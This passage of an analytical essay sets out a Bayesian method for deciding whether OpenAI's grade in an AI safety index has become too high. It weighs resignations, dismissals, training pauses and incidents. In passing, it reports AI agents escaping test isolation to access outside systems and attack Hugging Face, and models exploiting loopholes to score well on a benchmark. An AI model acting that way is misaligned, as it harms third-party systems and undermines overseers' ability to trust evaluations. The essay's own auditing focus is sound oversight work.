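Before changing a rating, an assessor should let the company respond. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies set times during an audit to correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. Auditors should limit these opportunities so that the company can't unduly influence the result. They should also document the company's replies and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so readers can see the objections and how the auditors dealt with them. If the two sides still disagree, they can go to arbitration, as long as this doesn't significantly delay the audit.

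A rater without inside access can do most of this by email. They could send the company the draft log with a few questions and allow 14 days for a reply. For OpenAI, the questions might be:

- Can the interim head of safety systems delay a launch if the executive in charge of research and safety disagrees?
- Can OpenAI's leaders still overrule its Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute recommended removing in July?
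- What has OpenAI changed about how it isolates agents during tests, and has anyone outside the company checked?
- Which training runs stopped during the pauses, and will OpenAI let an auditor see the computing records?
- Has METR's access changed since the dismissals?

A developer's reply to criticism can repeat evidence the assessor has already counted. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI responded to Robinson's criticism by saying it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The pauses are already in the log, so OpenAI's mention of them shouldn't lower the probability further. OpenAI also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. Both would be new evidence once somebody confirmed them.

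### When a company refuses to answer

If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should treat the refusal as evidence against the company, known as an adverse inference. They cite as precedents the financial auditing standard ISA 705 and its US counterpart, AS 3105. Under those standards, an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies their opinion or declines to give one, which is milder than assuming the worst. Brundage and colleagues also want a fair process for arbitrating disputes about access.

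Outside raters should be more cautious about drawing conclusions from a refusal, because companies have no agreement to give them access. A refusal is evidence that a company is overrated only if overrated companies refuse more often than others. If 60% of overrated companies ignored a rater's questions and 40% of the others did, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise the probability that a company is overrated from 20% to 27%. If a company's lawyers told it to ignore all such questions, its silence wouldn't change that probability. Silence is common, as four of the nine companies in the Index didn't answer its survey.

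A company's reason for withholding information also matters. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That is an adequate reason not to tell an assessor why it dismissed three people. But if OpenAI also wouldn't say whether METR's access has changed, an assessor could infer that the answer is unfavorable, because employee privacy doesn't justify withholding that information.

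A company's refusal to answer a question should affect only the rating of the practice the question was about. A rater who already gives no credit for undisclosed practices shouldn't also apply a likelihood ratio to the refusal, because that would penalise the company twice for withholding the same information.

### Grouping events that share a cause

An assessor can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one takes account of the events already counted:

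combined ratio = ratio for the first event × ratio for the second event, given the first

Robinson's resignation, for example, is partly a consequence of OpenAI's safety incidents, which the assessor has already counted. According to Mint, he wrote of those incidents that an environment where "things like this can happen" is no place to develop minds that could surpass ours.

Without a prior incident, a public resignation by the person who led OpenAI's safety reports might deserve a likelihood ratio of 3, if such resignations happened in a given year at 15% of overrated companies and 5% of the others. After a serious incident, they would become more common at both kinds of company. If the rates rose to 26% and 20%, the ratio would be only 1.3. An assessor who has already counted the incident should use the lower ratio.

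An assessor can decide whether to group two events by asking whether the second would have been about as likely if the first had not happened, and whether one underlying weakness could explain both. The access to Australian systems and the attack on Hugging Face probably stem from the same weakness, because in both cases OpenAI failed to keep its models away from outside systems. Counting them as two unrelated events, each with a ratio of 4, would raise the final probability in the calculation below from 51% to 81%.

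OpenAI's incident on 20 September is harder to classify. It was another failure to restrict an agent's internet access, but it came after OpenAI had had two months to fix the problem, so it is some evidence that the repairs were inadequate. The calculation groups it with the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who gave it a further ratio of 1.5 would end at 61%.

Favorable events also need to be grouped when they respond to the same problem. OpenAI paused some training in August, paused more in September and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, all after the same series of failures. Treating these as three independent signs of caution would give OpenAI too much credit.

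### The calculation

The calculation starts at a probability of 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability that the grade is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Head of safety leaves and safety merges with research | 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Hugging Face and related incidents | 4 | 2.00 | 67% |
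| Robinson's resignation, given the incidents | 1.3 | 2.60 | 72% |
| Training pauses and shelved release | 0.5 | 1.30 | 57% |
| Christiano joins the board | 0.8 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Dismissals, cause unknown | 1 | 1.04 | 51% |

The order of the rows doesn't affect the result, as long as each ratio takes account of related events elsewhere in the table.

The head of safety's departure has a ratio of 2. The merger makes the departure more significant, but OpenAI was also replacing executives with no safety role in the same months. The incidents have a ratio of 4 because METR confirmed the main facts about the Hugging Face attack and because OpenAI was responsible for isolating its own agents.

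The pauses and the shelved release together get a ratio of 0.5, the product of two-thirds for pausing after an incident and three-quarters for shelving the model. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't get more credit because OpenAI probably gave up less than it seemed to. The Standard reports that the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol at its annual conference instead, so it still had a new model to sell.

The appointment gets 0.8 because a careless company is somewhat less likely than a careful one to give a critic a role in approving releases. Christiano says his joining is not an endorsement, and his appointment hasn't yet changed any decision that outsiders know of.

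The ratio for the dismissals stays at 1 because the two sides give incompatible accounts. OpenAI says its investigation found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, according to Financial Express. Scripps News reports that the researchers fear the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. If an independent inquiry found that OpenAI had retaliated against the researchers, a ratio of 3 would raise the probability from 51% to 76%. If it found that they had leaked designs, the ratio would stay close to 1.

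An assessor could defend a ratio slightly above 1 even now, because disputed dismissals of safety staff are probably more common at companies with worse practices. A ratio of 1.2 would give 56%. But the reason for dismissal affects the rating so much that finding it out is more useful than refining the ratio. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others, and the committee could examine the evidence and publish a conclusion without releasing confidential details.

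### How far the result depends on the weights

A result of 51% looks precise, but other defensible assumptions give very different answers.

| Change to the calculation | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16 | 51% |
| Count Robinson's resignation as independent, with a ratio of 3 | 9.6 | 71% |
| Give the pauses and shelved release no credit | 8.32 | 68% |
| Take the square root of every ratio | 2.04 | 34% |
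| Start at 10% | 4.16 | 32% |
| Start at 30% | 4.16 | 64% |

The assessor can quickly check what happens if every event is less informative than they thought by taking the square root of each ratio. A ratio of 4 becomes 2, and a ratio of 0.5 becomes about 0.7, so good and bad news both count for less. With these weaker ratios, the whole log counts about as much as a single event with a ratio of 2.

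The error over Robinson's resignation changes only one of the six ratios but adds 20 percentage points to the result. The direction of the error is also predictable, because a dramatic failure usually leads to resignations, critical essays and further news reports, and an assessor who counts each of them separately will overestimate how much evidence there is.

Assessors can also unintentionally choose ratios that produce the answer they expect. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors specify their questions, measures and criteria before they see the results. A rater could similarly publish standard ratios for common events, such as the loss of a head of safety, and explain any departure from them. Two people could set the ratios separately and compare them. If one arrives at 30% and the other at 70%, readers should see both figures.

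### Choosing a threshold

The comparison of harms that applies to review notices also gives a threshold for lowering a grade. An assessor should lower it when the probability that it is too high exceeds this value:

threshold = harm from a wrong downgrade ÷ (harm from a wrong downgrade + harm from a stale grade)

If a stale grade does three times as much harm as a wrong downgrade, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Every row of the table above exceeds that, so an assessor with this view should re-score OpenAI under any of the assumptions.

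If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the verdict depends on the weights. The main calculation gives 51%, just above the threshold, but lowering the ratio for the pauses and shelved release from 0.5 to 0.48 would bring it below. Nobody can estimate these ratios that accurately. An assessor should report that the evidence is inconclusive and keep investigating.

How much harm a wrong rating does depends on who uses it. A government agency that relies on the grade to decide whether OpenAI's agents can work on its systems could suffer serious harm if the grade is too high. For an investor who reads it as one of many sources, a grade that is too high may be about as bad as one that is too low. A rater with both kinds of reader can publish the probability and let them apply their own thresholds.

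A threshold of 25% is also too low in practice. An assessor starting from 20% needs a combined ratio of only 1.33 to reach it, so one moderately bad piece of news would justify a new score. Re-scoring takes work, which the assessor should include when setting the threshold. If a wrong downgrade does one unit of harm, a stale grade does three, and the work of re-scoring counts as half a unit whatever the outcome, the threshold rises to 37.5%. The result of the main calculation still exceeds this threshold, but the result of the square-root version no longer does.

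A review notice needs less evidence than a new score. If a stale grade and a wrong downgrade are equally harmful, and a needless notice does a third as much harm as either, a notice is justified when the probability that the grade is stale exceeds 25%. OpenAI would have passed that threshold in July, when two events alone, the loss of its head of safety and the merger, raised the probability to 33%.

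The threshold for issuing a notice should be higher than the starting probability, or every company will be under review before anything has happened. If a stale grade is three times as harmful as a wrong downgrade, and a needless notice does the same harm as before, the threshold would be 10%. That is useless to an assessor who starts every company at 20%. They would have to reconsider their estimates of these harms, or accept that they don't trust their own ratings.

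An assessor following the procedure in real time could have issued a notice on 31 July with a 90-day limit. The review would have ended on 29 October, late enough to take account of the pauses, the board appointment and the dismissals. If the probability was still close to the threshold then, the assessor could have extended the review once, with a published reason, or left the grade unchanged and explained the doubt.

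### What a lower grade would look like

A probability of 51% describes how likely the grade is to be too high, not how much too high it is. To find the new grade, the assessor has to re-score the affected domain. If OpenAI lost a full letter in one of the six domains, its overall score would fall by one-sixth of a point:

2.28 − 1/6 = 2.11

A score between 2.0 and 2.3 is a C, so OpenAI would keep its grade. It would also remain ahead of Google DeepMind, which scored 2.01. Readers who looked only at the overall grade would not see the change.

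OpenAI would have to lose a total of more than 1.68 points across the six domains to fall to a C-. Losing a full letter in two domains would be enough. Its score would drop to 1.95, below Google DeepMind's. An assessor therefore needs strong reasons to decide that an event affects two domains instead of one.

A change to one indicator has less effect in a domain with more indicators. Current harms has nine and existential safety has four. If indicators had equal weight within each domain, lowering one by a full letter would reduce OpenAI's overall score by about 0.02 in current harms and about 0.04 in existential safety. No single indicator could then lower the current harms grade by a full letter, because it would have to fall nine points on a scale that goes up to 4.3. However, the Index's reviewers choose their own weights, so they could treat one serious incident as decisive.

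The simplest approach would be to publish the revised domain grade next to the overall one. A notice that OpenAI's grade for current harms had fallen from a C to a D would be more informative than a statement that its overall grade was still a C.

### Publishing the reasons

Brundage and colleagues list what an audit report should contain, and most of it suits a revised rating. The report should define its scope and explain any exclusions, including those caused by refused access. It should also give the auditor's conclusions and reservations, the reasoning behind each conclusion, how much confidence readers can have in the findings, and recommendations for fixing any problems.

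For OpenAI, the assessor would publish the log, the company's replies, the ratios and the table of alternative results. They would explain that they hadn't verified how much training OpenAI stopped and had left the dismissals out of the calculation. They would state what evidence would change the decision, such as an outside check of how OpenAI isolates its agents.

If the assessor publishes the ratios, a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate the result in a minute. But publishing them might encourage companies to stage events that earn credit, such as short pauses in which they give up little. The assessor can reduce that risk by giving credit only after establishing what the company gave up.

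### Reviewing the decision

The result could change quickly because the calculation leaves out OpenAI's news from November and December 2026, which an assessor would consider at the next review. On 9 October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details within weeks. By 19 November, the newsletter writer Zvi was describing OpenAI's "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195*, and later wrote in *AI #197* that the company was allowing at least some form of them.

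OpenAI had therefore kept at least part of its promise. Before assigning this a ratio, the assessor would need to know what the evaluators could see and whether they could publish criticism without OpenAI's permission. A ratio of 0.7 would lower the probability from 51% to 42%.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The assessor should find out whether the company had fixed the earlier model's failure to stay within its authorised limits. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some favourable evidence from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up that tested how often models exploited loopholes to score well without completing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. Two Anthropic models did so 4.1% of the time, and Google DeepMind's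 Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

This result is relevant because the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying to find out how their test was scored. It belongs under current harms, which already includes safety benchmarks. But a well-behaved model doesn't show that OpenAI's isolation works, and the assessor still needs to know whether it does.

The assessor can partly check the whole calculation against the next edition of the Index. As of 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute had not published an edition later than the summer one. When the next edition comes out, the assessor should compare the reviewers' reasons as well as the grades. A full-letter drop in OpenAI's current harms grade would confirm the hypothesis if the reviewers made it because of the Hugging Face attack, but not if they made it because of a new benchmark.

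An unchanged grade will be harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have been overrated in July and then improved enough to earn the same grade. The reviewers' comments on the summer's events could help to show whether that happened. One company's result can't show whether 51% was a good estimate, but an assessor who keeps a record can check many such estimates together. Of 20 ratings that the assessor thought had about a 50% chance of being too high, roughly ten should turn out to have been too high.
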